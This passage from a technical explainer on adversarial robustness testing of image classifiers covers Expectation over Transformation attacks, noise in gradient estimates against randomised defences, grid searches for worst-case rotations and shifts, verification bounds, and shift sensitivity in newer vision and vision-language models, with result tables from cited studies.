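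Unlike a hard limit, such as 16 per pixel, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the result will be hard to notice. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are noticeable and others imperceptible.

### Why rendering is linear at a fixed pose

To apply EOT to a 3D object, the attacker has to differentiate through the renderer. This is easier than it sounds. At a fixed pose and in fixed lighting, each pixel of the rendering shows one small spot on the surface, and its colour is a weighted blend of the texture points around that spot. A pixel might be 0.7 times texture point 5 plus 0.3 times texture point 6. With all these weights in a matrix $M$, and the background and other constant terms in $b$, the rendered picture is

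$$t(x)=Mx+b.$$

If the score rises by $g$ when that pixel gets one unit brighter, the pixel contributes $0.7g$ to the gradient for point 5 and $0.3g$ to the gradient for point 6. To get the texture gradient from the whole image, the attacker multiplies the pixel gradients by the transpose of $M$. Turning the object changes $M$ in a complicated way, but the attacker optimises only the texture, so EOT does not require the derivative with respect to the pose.

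Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to report which texture coordinates lie behind each pixel, and computed $M$ and $b$ from those coordinates. The formula holds for a simple renderer, but would fail if, for example, light bounced from one painted surface to another or an overexposed pixel stayed white regardless of its paint.

Every new pose needs a new $M$ and $b$, which takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged over batches of 40 poses but reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, adding at least 8 new poses each time. Maximum reuse cuts the rendering to a fifth, but a thousand steps then cover only about 8,000 different poses instead of 40,000. An unrepresentative set of poses also stays in the batch for several steps, so its errors persist.

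### Results in simulation

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels and the parameter ranges given earlier. The flat images were the first 1,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The objects were ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, with 20 targets each.

| | 2D images | Simulated 3D objects |
|---|---|---|
| Images, or object and target pairs | 1,000 | 200 |
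| Random transformations for each | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average success rate | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| Standard deviation across cases | 4.4 points | 21.7 points |
| True label, altered version | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| True label, unaltered version | 70.0% | 68.8% |

The classifier gave the target label to the unaltered pictures and objects only 0.01% of the time, so practically all of the targeted success comes from the perturbation. The perturbation explains less of the success when an attacker wants any wrong label, because the classifier mislabelled the altered objects in 99% of views but also mislabelled the unaltered ones in 31%.

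The attack also had to alter the objects far more than the flat images, with about a hundred times the average LAB distance per pixel, and it still succeeded less often on the objects.

#### The spread behind the averages

The mean success rate for objects is only 16.6 points below the maximum of 100%, so with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, some pairs must lie far below the mean. Athalye and colleagues describe a long left tail. For example, 178 pairs with a success rate of 91% and 22 pairs with 21% would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. Testing each pair on only 100 poses adds about 4 points of noise at a success rate of 83%, far too little to explain the spread.

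The 83% success rate describes EOT's results poorly, because EOT works better than that for most pairs of object and target and badly for a minority. A tester who tries only one pair could easily pick one from either group.

The way Athalye and colleagues chose $\lambda$ gives another hint of this. They tried four values for each pair and looked for one that kept success above 90% on 100 transformations they had set aside. Since the final mean was 83.4%, a fair number of pairs presumably missed that threshold at all four values. (The paper describes keeping the *smallest* $\lambda$ that passed, which would normally mean the most visible perturbation. The largest would make more sense, so this may be a slip.)

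For flat images the spread is much smaller, but 96.4% still means that the average image failed under 36 of its 1,000 transformations. These failures could be scattered at random, or they could all come from one part of the range, such as strong rotation combined with the smallest scale. In the second case, an image would fail much more often for a camera that frequently views it under those conditions. Plotting the failures against angle, scale and brightness would show which pattern is present.

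### How far the logarithm leans towards the worst case

Two hypothetical perturbations, each tested at ten equally likely poses, show how strongly EOT's average of log-probabilities penalises a failing view:

| Measure | 0.9 at nine poses, 0.001 at one | 0.5 at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.810 | 0.500 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.786 | −0.693 |
| Lowest probability | 0.001 | 0.500 |

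An attacker who averaged probabilities would choose the first perturbation. EOT prefers the second, as the max-min perturbation objective would.

The gradients explain the difference. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the target label has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its logit is $1-p$, while the derivative of its probability is $p(1-p)$. At the pose with $p=0.001$, the first derivative is about ten times larger than at a pose with $p=0.9$, and the second is about ninety times smaller. Failing poses therefore have a strong influence on the attack when it averages log-probabilities, but almost none when it averages probabilities.

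The effect is limited, though. If the bad pose's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the first perturbation's mean log-probability improves to −0.555 and it again scores higher under EOT, even though the attack still fails at that pose. The second perturbation would score higher under the max-min perturbation objective in both cases.

For untargeted attacks the effect is reversed, because the loss on the true label keeps growing at poses where the attack has already succeeded. Suppose a perturbation gives the true label a probability of 0.001 at nine poses and 0.999 at the tenth. Its average loss is 6.2. A perturbation that holds the true label at 0.1 everywhere averages only 2.3, so the first scores higher under EOT even though it leaves the classifier almost certain of the right answer at one pose. The gradient is also nearly zero at that pose, so further steps do little to fix it. Without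 a target label, the logarithm therefore doesn't reliably protect against poses where the attack fails.

### Noise from too few draws

The average gradient over $n$ independent draws has random error proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws and roughly four times as much computation.

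Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much gradients vary between random draws on a classifier that applies a random sequence of transformations to each picture, from a pool of 33 that includes blur, noise, colour changes and rotation. They reduced each gradient to its signs, +1 where a pixel should get brighter and −1 where it should get darker, because many attacks, like the fast method, use only the sign. They found a variance of 0.97, on a scale where 0 means that all draws agree and 1 means that the signs are no better than coin tosses.

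A rough calculation shows what this means for an attacker. If the signal is equally strong in every pixel and the noise follows a bell curve, then a variance of 0.97 corresponds to a single draw giving the right direction for 59% of the pixels. Averaging helps slowly:

| Draws averaged per step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels moved in the right direction | 59% | 69% | 76% | 84% | 92% |

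More steps can partly replace more draws. For an idealised smooth and convex problem, Sitawarin and colleagues cite a bound on the error after $T$ steps that is proportional to $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. With $n$ draws per step, the second term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, so for a given $\sigma$ it depends only on the total number of draws, $nT$. Attacks on neural networks don't meet these conditions, and a sign-based attack moves a pixel by the full step even when that pixel's average gradient is almost pure noise. The bound still suggests that a test with few draws and few steps leaves both error terms large.

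#### More draws did not rescue the standard attack

Sitawarin and colleagues then varied the number of draws. They used 1,000 test pictures from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and allowed changes of up to 16 per pixel. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after 200 steps, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| What the attack maximises | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
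|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses (standard EOT) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Loss on the averaged probabilities | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Margin on the averaged logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

The margin is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the true label. Standard EOT did not improve with four times as many draws, while both alternatives improved steadily. This is likely because the classifier averages its probabilities over many transformed copies before choosing a label, whereas standard EOT scores each copy separately. The attack was also untargeted, so copies that the classifier already mislabelled had the most influence on the gradient.

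The comparison isn't entirely clean because standard EOT drew a new order of transformations for each copy, while the other attacks kept the order the same for all copies within a step. The published margins of error, around half a point, cover the classifier's randomness but not the attack's, because Sitawarin and colleagues generated each set of adversarial pictures once and scored it ten times. Standard EOT with 10 draws and 200 steps appears twice in their results, at 73.4% and 74.5%. The apparent rise to 76.1% with 20 draws may just be this kind of variation.

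Fixing the order of transformations lowered accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, even though it slightly biases the gradient because each step uses only one order. The variance of the signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but this doubled its distance from 1, which measures how much the draws agree.

The strongest attack combined the margin on averaged logits with two other changes. One gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's shortcut connections. The other, called AggMo, keeps several running averages of past gradients, so that draws from earlier steps continue to help. The combined attack cut accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 70.8% under standard EOT and 89.0% without an attack. Accuracy fell to 23% with AggMo alone and to 51% with the other changes but no running average.

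A tester who used only standard EOT would have reported that the system withstood the attack on seven pictures in ten, when the true figure was at most one in sixteen. AutoAttack, a widely used set of ready-made attacks, did even worse in its mode for randomised systems. With 20 draws per step, it left accuracy at 88.6%, about the same as with no attack. The error was smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, where standard EOT left accuracy at 33.8% and the strongest attack left it at 29.9%.

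### How many draws recent tests use

Recent papers mostly use between 5 and 10 draws, largely to limit computation. Many of them test purification defences, which use a generative model to clean each input before classifying it, and every draw means running that model again. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore limits its attack to 8 draws and 20 steps, and leaves one competing defence out of the test because of the computation it requires.

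*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared 1, 5 and 10 draws. Five worked much better than one, while ten added little and took far longer, so the paper used five. That is reasonable for the attack it tested, but five draws can't be assumed to suit another system. In the Imagenette test, the better attacks were still improving between 10 and 20 draws.

A flat curve can also mislead testers into thinking an attack has reached its limit. Standard EOT's results barely changed between 5 and 20 draws, yet a better objective made the attack much stronger. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns that weak attacks make randomised systems look too robust, and it raises the number of steps from 10 to 100 to check. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.1% under one type of pixel limit. But every attack in that comparison used 5 draws, so it provides little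 evidence about whether 5 was enough. Varying the draws, the steps and the objective would be more convincing.

### Getting more from the same draws

An attacker can also reduce the noise without adding draws. Ten random angles between −30 and 30 degrees may fall mostly on one side of zero. Stratified sampling prevents this by taking one random angle from each six-degree band. The expected gradient stays the same, but the estimate varies less from one set of draws to the next.

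*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) used this method to train a robot, drawing random time values instead of angles. The method halved one component of the gradient noise, the same gain as doubling the number of draws. Pairing each random noise pattern with its opposite, known as antithetic sampling, removed another 17%. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) found that antithetic sampling generally did poorly compared with other variance-reduction methods.

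Both results are plausible, because whether pairing helps depends on how the gradient varies with the angle. If the gradient changes steadily from left tilt to right tilt, the errors at +20 and −20 degrees cancel. If it depends only on the size of the tilt, the second draw just repeats the first. Stratifying looks like the safer choice for EOT, although neither paper deals with adversarial attacks. It removes only the noise due to the stratified parameter, so spreading the angles evenly does not reduce the noise from random brightness.

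Testing two perturbations on the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers, removes much of the random variation from the difference between them and makes it easier to tell which is better. *DRIFT* (2025) does this when it maps how a randomised classifier's loss changes around an image, reusing one random sequence at every point and averaging over 128 draws.

#### When views pull in different directions

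Averaging has problems besides noise. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) optimised the paint of a simulated car so that a detector would miss it. They point out that similar viewpoints produce nearly the same gradient, which inflates the update, while different viewpoints can produce gradients that cancel.

Their remedy ranks the views in each batch by how badly the attack is doing on them, worst first. The hardest view keeps its whole gradient. They remove from each later gradient any component along the earlier ones, whether it agrees or conflicts with them, and average what is left. A simpler problem is that a distant car covers few pixels, so only scattered points of its texture receive any gradient. They fix this by copying those values to neighbouring points on the surface.

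The table shows how well two detectors still found the car, as average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Liang and colleagues optimised against YOLOv3 only:

| Method | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.8 | 41.0 |
| With conflicts removed | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| With gaps in the texture filled | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| With both | 2.2 | 14.6 |

Filling the gaps helped considerably more than removing conflicts, but it added 18% to the time per step, compared with 5% for removing conflicts. Removing conflicts keeps the hardest view's gradient and adjusts the others where they conflict with it, so the update no longer estimates the gradient of the average and moves some way towards the max-min perturbation objective.

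*Beyond the Patch* (2026), an attack on robot arms that uses a textured object, samples distant views at first and gradually shifts to close ones. Because the last steps concentrate on close views, the attacker has to check the finished texture over the full range of distances.

### Fresh draws for the final score

An attacker who scores a perturbation on the same transformations used to optimise it will overestimate its success, so the final test needs newly drawn transformations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined how much this matters for classifiers with a purification defence. It found that the averaged EOT gradient was only slightly more similar to the gradient from a new draw than the gradients from two single draws were to each other. The paper concludes that EOT is not sufficient for testing such systems. That seems too harsh if the attacker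 must choose a perturbation before the draw, because no single perturbation can follow the gradient of every draw. Using more draws would improve the estimate of the average but would not make it match each draw's gradient.

The final score also needs enough random draws, separate from those used in the attack. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) saved its finished adversarial pictures and then ran a randomised defence on them repeatedly. In three trials, accuracy under attack was 48%, 57% and 58% with one run per picture, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 runs. The repeats take less time this way because the tester doesn't have to rerun the attack. For one defence, scoring took 27 seconds per picture, compared with 13 minutes for the standard procedure.

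Poor scoring can also make a system look less safe than it is. When the MEFA researchers rescored adversarial pictures from an earlier attack, the defence was substantially more accurate than it had appeared at the attack stage. One possible cause is counting a picture as broken as soon as a single random run goes wrong. Using AutoAttack's standard mode, Sitawarin and colleagues measured 85% accuracy when they averaged over ten runs, but 77% when they counted a picture as broken after one misclassification at any point during the attack.

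## Searching for the worst rotation and translation

Random draws estimate a classifier's average performance, but a few draws can easily miss the most harmful transformation. A tester who only rotates and shifts the picture has just three numbers to choose, so it is practical to try hundreds of combinations on every test picture. Engstrom and colleagues did this for three image collections and compared the results with those of searches that require less computation.

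### The transformation set

They allowed rotations up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's size in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. With positions measured from the centre, a rotation by $\theta$ and a shift by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ move the pixel at $(u,v)$ to the position $(u',v')$, where

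$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

Rotating or translating an image usually moves its pixels to positions between whole pixels, so the program blends neighbouring values. Anything that moves outside the frame is lost, and the program fills the gaps with black.

### Gradient search, worst-of-k and the grid

Gradient search, which needs white-box access, starts from a random rotation and shift. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, changes all three in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range.

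In worst-of-k, the tester draws $k$ random transformations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Engstrom and colleagues used $k=10$. A tester who keeps the draw with the highest loss should also check whether the classifier mislabels any of the others. With a thousand categories, the true label can be the top prediction with a probability of 0.3 in one draw and rank second with 0.45 in another, so the correctly classified draw has the higher loss.

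Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of $5\times5\times31=775$ transformations. The angles are 2 degrees apart, and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

Computing a gradient takes about as long as running the classifier once, so 200 steps take the equivalent of roughly 400 runs. That is 40 times as many runs as worst-of-10 and about half as many as the full grid. The grid is only practical because there are so few parameters. Adding five sizes would raise the number of combinations to 3,875, and adding five brightness levels as well would raise it to 19,375. A grid is infeasible for pixel perturbations because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values.

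### Accuracy of the standard classifiers

The table shows the share of test images that conventionally trained networks labelled correctly. The networks date from 2017, and the ImageNet one was a ResNet-50.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
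| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled three in five pictures correctly after a random rotation and shift, but grid search found a combination that caused an error for almost every picture. The MNIST result is more surprising because the digit classifier looked robust under random transformations, with 94% accuracy, yet for three quarters of the digits some rotation and shift caused an error.

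Engstrom and colleagues also searched shifts and rotations separately:

| Worst case over | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Both together | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Rotations caused more errors than shifts on all three datasets, but testing each on its own misses many failures. On MNIST, the classifier failed on 10% of the digits under shifts alone and 29% under rotations alone, so at most 39% failed under one or the other. It failed on 74% under the combined grid. For at least a third of the digits, the classifier failed only when a rotation and a shift occurred together.

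### Why gradient search fails here

On MNIST, gradient search did clearly more harm than a single random draw, though less than worst-of-10. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, taking 200 gradient steps from a random transformation did about as much harm as a single random draw, and slightly less on CIFAR-10. That could happen if the search was scored at its last step, because a step can move away from a transformation that had already fooled the classifier. Keeping the worst transformation found during the search would avoid this.

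Engstrom and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, including some with special training, and found that trying ten random rotations and translations lowered accuracy more than gradient search did on every one. By contrast, gradient methods reliably find pixel perturbations that cause high loss.

They explain the difference by plotting the loss against rotation and sideways shift for individual pictures. The plots show many peaks, most of them low. Suppose a picture's loss rises to 0.6 at 6 degrees, dips at 10 and reaches 2.5 at 14, where the classifier first gets the label wrong. A search that starts at 4 degrees climbs to 6 and stays there. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The search is much more likely to get stuck with only three numbers to change than with thousands of pixels, where an attacker can usually find some direction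 that still raises the loss.

The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered. Engstrom and colleagues marked these angles for 50 random ImageNet pictures and found that they form separate bands, with correctly classified angles in between. Real classifiers therefore often have no single limit below which every angle is safe. A tester who checks only 30 degrees left and right, assuming that the largest angles are the hardest, can miss a failure at 12 degrees.

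Averaging the loss over many pictures hides this roughness, because the peaks for different pictures fall in different places and largely cancel out. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) shifted 1,000 pictures by up to 10 pixels and plotted the average loss of four ImageNet networks. The surfaces were generally smooth, and the paper treats the networks as nearly unaffected by such shifts. That approximation is reasonable for an attack that relies on averages, but a smooth average is little evidence of how the loss varies for any one picture.

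Gradients are sometimes useful. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist pixel perturbations, gradient search reduced accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 58.3% for a single random draw, though worst-of-10 reduced it further, to 19.4%. A tester who wants to use gradients should start from many random transformations and keep the worst result found, counting the starting points. With ten starting draws, this guarantees a result at least as strong as worst-of-10 on the same draws.

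### What the padding controls rule out

Rotating or shifting a picture cuts off content at the edges and adds black areas. Either change could cause errors that have little to do with rotation itself, so Engstrom and colleagues ran two controls.

In the first, they placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded pictures:

| | CIFAR-10, original frame | CIFAR-10, black canvas | ImageNet, original frame | ImageNet, black canvas |
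|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.6% | 91.8% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| One random draw | 60.9% | 70.2% | 63.4% | 46.6% |
| Worst-of-10 | 20.1% | 25.5% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Worst shift | 66.2% | 83.4% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Worst rotation | 24.7% | 12.4% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| Worst combination | 2.8% | 6.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% |

Accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift stayed very low even though the whole picture was visible, so lost content can't be the main cause. Lost content does seem to matter for shifts on CIFAR-10, where the worst shift lowered accuracy by 26 points in the original frame but only 8 on the canvas. On ImageNet, all the results were worse on the canvas. The networks may have learned to rely on the picture being in the middle of its black frame, but the paper doesn't test this.

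The other control filled the gaps on CIFAR-10 with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Accuracy under random transformations rose from 60.8% to 66.4%, so the black corners had caused some of the average damage. Under the grid search it fell from 8.1% to 5.4%, which rules out black corners as the source of the worst-case failures. (The 8.1% is hard to reconcile with the 2.8% in the main results, since the network, the black fill and the stated set-up are the same. A coarser grid would explain it, but the paper doesn't mention one. Both figures are very low, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is right.)

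The controls do not rule out some other causes. A mirrored edge is as artificial as a black one, and blending neighbouring pixels slightly blurs every rotated image.

### Vulnerability varies between pictures

On CIFAR-10, a random transformation causes an error 39% of the time. This could mean that every picture is misclassified under 39% of transformations, or that 39% of pictures are always misclassified and the rest never are. Worst-of-10 tries 10 random transformations on each picture and counts an error if any of them causes one, so it would give an error rate of about 99% in the first case and 39% in the second.

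Measured accuracy is 20.1% when a picture must be classified correctly on all ten random draws, which is between the results expected in two extreme cases. If every picture had the same 39.1% chance of failing on each independent draw, accuracy would be $0.609^{10}$, or about 0.7%. If some pictures always failed and the others never did, accuracy would stay at 60.9% however many draws the tester made.

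More generally, let $p$ be the share of transformations under which a picture fails. Worst-of-$k$ accuracy is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over all pictures. For a fixed average of $p$, this accuracy is lowest when $p$ is the same for every picture, so any accuracy above that minimum shows that some pictures are more vulnerable than others. Some of this variation comes from pictures that the classifier gets wrong even unaltered. To allow for this, the third row below is calculated as if those pictures always fail and the others are equally vulnerable.

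| Worst-of-10 accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all pictures were equally vulnerable | 55% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| If all correctly labelled pictures were equally vulnerable | 59% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Measured | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |

Even with this allowance, the measured figures are much higher than they would be if all images were equally vulnerable. A simple mixture comes close to the CIFAR-10 results: 30% of images fail under 4% of transformations, 40% fail under 35%, and 30% fail under 80%. This mixture gives 60.8% accuracy under one random draw and 20.5% under worst-of-10. Many other mixtures would fit as well, so the results establish that vulnerability varies across images but not exactly how it is distributed.

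The grid broke 97% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so most aren't safe even though the failures are concentrated in some of them. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each picture and found that most pictures had only a few, while a substantial minority failed at 20% or more of the points.

To estimate how often random transformations cause vulnerable pictures to be mislabelled, a tester can divide the accuracy lost under random transformations by the accuracy lost under the grid search. This assumes that pictures mislabelled before any transformation stay mislabelled, and that the random draws and the grid cover the same range.

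| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost under a random draw | 5.1 points | 31.7 points | 12.6 points |
| Accuracy lost under the grid | 73.3 points | 89.8 points | 44.5 points |
| Average share of transformations that break a vulnerable picture | 7% | 35% | 28% |

Most MNIST digits are vulnerable, but each vulnerable digit fails under only about one transformation in fourteen, so random tests rarely catch the failures. Fewer ImageNet pictures are vulnerable, but the vulnerable ones fail often.

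The spread also determines how much worst-of-k can find. The chance of catching at least one failure depends on the picture's own failing share:

| Share of transformations that fail | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 775 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Trying ten random transformations on each picture mostly catches the pictures that fail often. A picture that survives all ten could still fail under as much as a quarter of the transformation set, at 95% confidence. Worst-of-10 can therefore show quickly that a classifier is weak, but it is poor evidence that a picture is safe.

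### Earlier measurements and one-pixel shifts

Engstrom and colleagues credit *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) with first showing that small rotations and shifts fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Manitest* measures how large a transformation must be to change the network's label for a picture. It uses the Fast Marching algorithm, which works outwards from the unaltered picture in order of distance until it reaches a transformation that changes the label. This gives a distance for each picture instead of an accuracy for a fixed range of transformations. The two measures are related, because if the smallest rotation that fools the network on a picture is 12 degrees, that picture counts as a failure in any complete search that allows rotations of 12 degrees or more.

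*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) extended this approach to ImageNet networks and compared worst-case with random transformations. Its algorithm, ManiFool, follows gradients step by step towards the point where the label changes, while staying among images that the permitted transformations can produce. Engstrom and colleagues object that ManiFool's distance measure is harder to interpret than degrees and pixels. They also question how close a gradient method can get to the true worst case on such a rough loss surface. Their own results make that doubt reasonable, but they did not compare ManiFool with grid search.

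Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted or resized each of 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. They used predetermined changes rather than searching for the worst ones. In some set-ups, the label changed for nearly 30% of the images.

How often a one-pixel shift changed the label depended heavily on the set-up. Moving a square crop of the picture by one pixel changed the label from one version of ResNet50 6% of the time. When the picture was shrunk and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label 20% of the time. For a version of the same network from another software package, the figures were 14% and 29%. The crop figures are probably a better guide to ordinary photographs, because these networks had trained on crops and not on small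 pictures surrounded by black.

They trace the problem to subsampling. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the picture, so shifting the picture should shift the response and, after summing over positions, leave the label unchanged. But most networks keep only some positions between layers to save computation. Suppose a detector responds only when an ear is exactly centred on it, and the network keeps every second position. The network then detects the ear at even positions and misses it at odd ones. In one of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, the subsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

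Azulay and Weiss supported this by training classifiers on a network's intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones. Subsampling probably also causes some of the roughness that makes gradient search fail, since a slight rotation moves each part of an image onto or off the positions the network keeps.

### What a grid can miss

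If a one-pixel shift can change a label, a grid with shifts 12 pixels apart leaves large gaps. The 2-degree steps are also coarse on ImageNet, where each moves the edge of the image by about 5 pixels. The ImageNet classifier's true worst-case accuracy could therefore be below 31.4%, and it can't be higher if the transformation set includes every grid point.

To rule out failures between grid points, a tester needs a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change. Let the margin be the true label's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong label. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per degree and the angles are $h$ degrees apart, a margin above $Lh/2$ at every grid point proves that no angle in between changes the label. With $h=2$ and $L=1.5$, a margin of 2 is enough, but at a margin of 1 the tester has to add more angles nearby.

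*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) uses such a limit in a search called GeoRobust. Whenever the search stops, it gives the worst loss it has found and a bound on how much worse the true maximum could be. The search took seconds for an ImageNet picture on ResNet50. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), Batten, Zheng and colleagues instead compute ranges that provably contain every pixel value the transformations can produce, then check the network on all of them at once. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

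Guarantees are still hard to obtain for changes in 3D viewpoint. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested camera rotations of up to 5 degrees on networks from a verification competition. For CIFAR-10, it proved that 69% of cases were safe when the camera rolled, which only rotates the picture, but just 10% when it tilted up or down and 7% when it turned sideways. For networks that classify traffic signs, it proved no cases safe, and 178 timed out. The classifier may still be safe in an unproven case, because the method may have timed out or used bounds that were too loose. A grid search is still useful in such cases, since any failure it finds is real.

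### Newer classifiers and small shifts

The 2017 tests measured the accuracy of old networks. Some later classifiers are more stable under small shifts, but the gap between accuracy under random shifts and accuracy under the worst shift remains.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop within a larger picture, so real scenery entered on one side and left on the other. This avoids the black or mirrored edges of the earlier tests, and they chose pictures in which the main object stayed in view throughout. The table gives the share of pictures whose label stayed the same, whether or not it was correct:

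| Classifier | Random shift, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

ConvNeXt-L is a newer convolutional network than ResNet50, and both learned from ImageNet's labelled pictures. Open-CLIP learned from two billion pictures with captions, and DINOv2 from a huge collection of pictures without labels. The worst shift of up to 9 pixels changed the label for 30% of pictures with ResNet50 and 16% with DINOv2. ConvNeXt-L did best of the four and open-CLIP did worst, so the quantity of training data alone doesn't explain the differences. The comparison is somewhat unfair to open-CLIP, because Shifman and Weiss assigned its labels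 by a different method.

Label changes were again concentrated in a subset of pictures. With DINOv2, a random shift of up to 9 pixels changed the label 4.1% of the time, and 15.8% of pictures changed label under at least one such shift. Those pictures therefore changed label under about 26% of shifts, on average. The same calculation gives 26% to 28% for the other three classifiers.

The paper's headline figure is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures in the best models. This measures how often the worst one-pixel shift changes which of 1,300 similar pictures is closest in the network's representation. That matters for image search, but the label is much more stable. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the closest picture 38% of the time and the label 6.5% of the time.

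In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested Azulay and Weiss's subsampling explanation by removing the effects of subsampling from a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Their baseline, XCiT-Small, labelled 82.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and kept its label under 91.4% of random shifts, but its accuracy fell to 70.9% under the worst of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels. The modified network labelled 81.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, kept its label under 99.5% of random shifts, and scored 81.3% under the worst shift. This strongly supports Azulay and Weiss's explanation. The modified network took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the baseline.

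The 169 shifts were cyclic, so pixels leaving one side of the picture came back on the other. Cameras don't do this, so performance under cyclic shifts can be misleading. Shifman and Weiss tested an earlier network designed to ignore cyclic shifts and found that a realistic one-pixel shift could still change the closest picture about 10% of the time. Michaeli and Soudry therefore added realistic crops. Their network still did better on these than the other transformers they tried, and a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

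Both studies cover only small shifts, so they don't measure how the newer classifiers would perform on the 775-point grid, which includes rotations of up to 30 degrees.

### Vision-language models

Many current systems answer questions about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested eight such vision-language models from three open families, Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision. They asked multiple-choice questions and counted how often the answer changed after a transformation, along with the share of pictures on which it changed at least once. On the SEEDBench question set, three of the models gave these results:

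| Model | Shift: trials changed | Shift: pictures affected | Rotation: trials changed | Rotation: pictures affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.7% | 22.9% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.5% | 35.5% | 25.9% | 34.1% |

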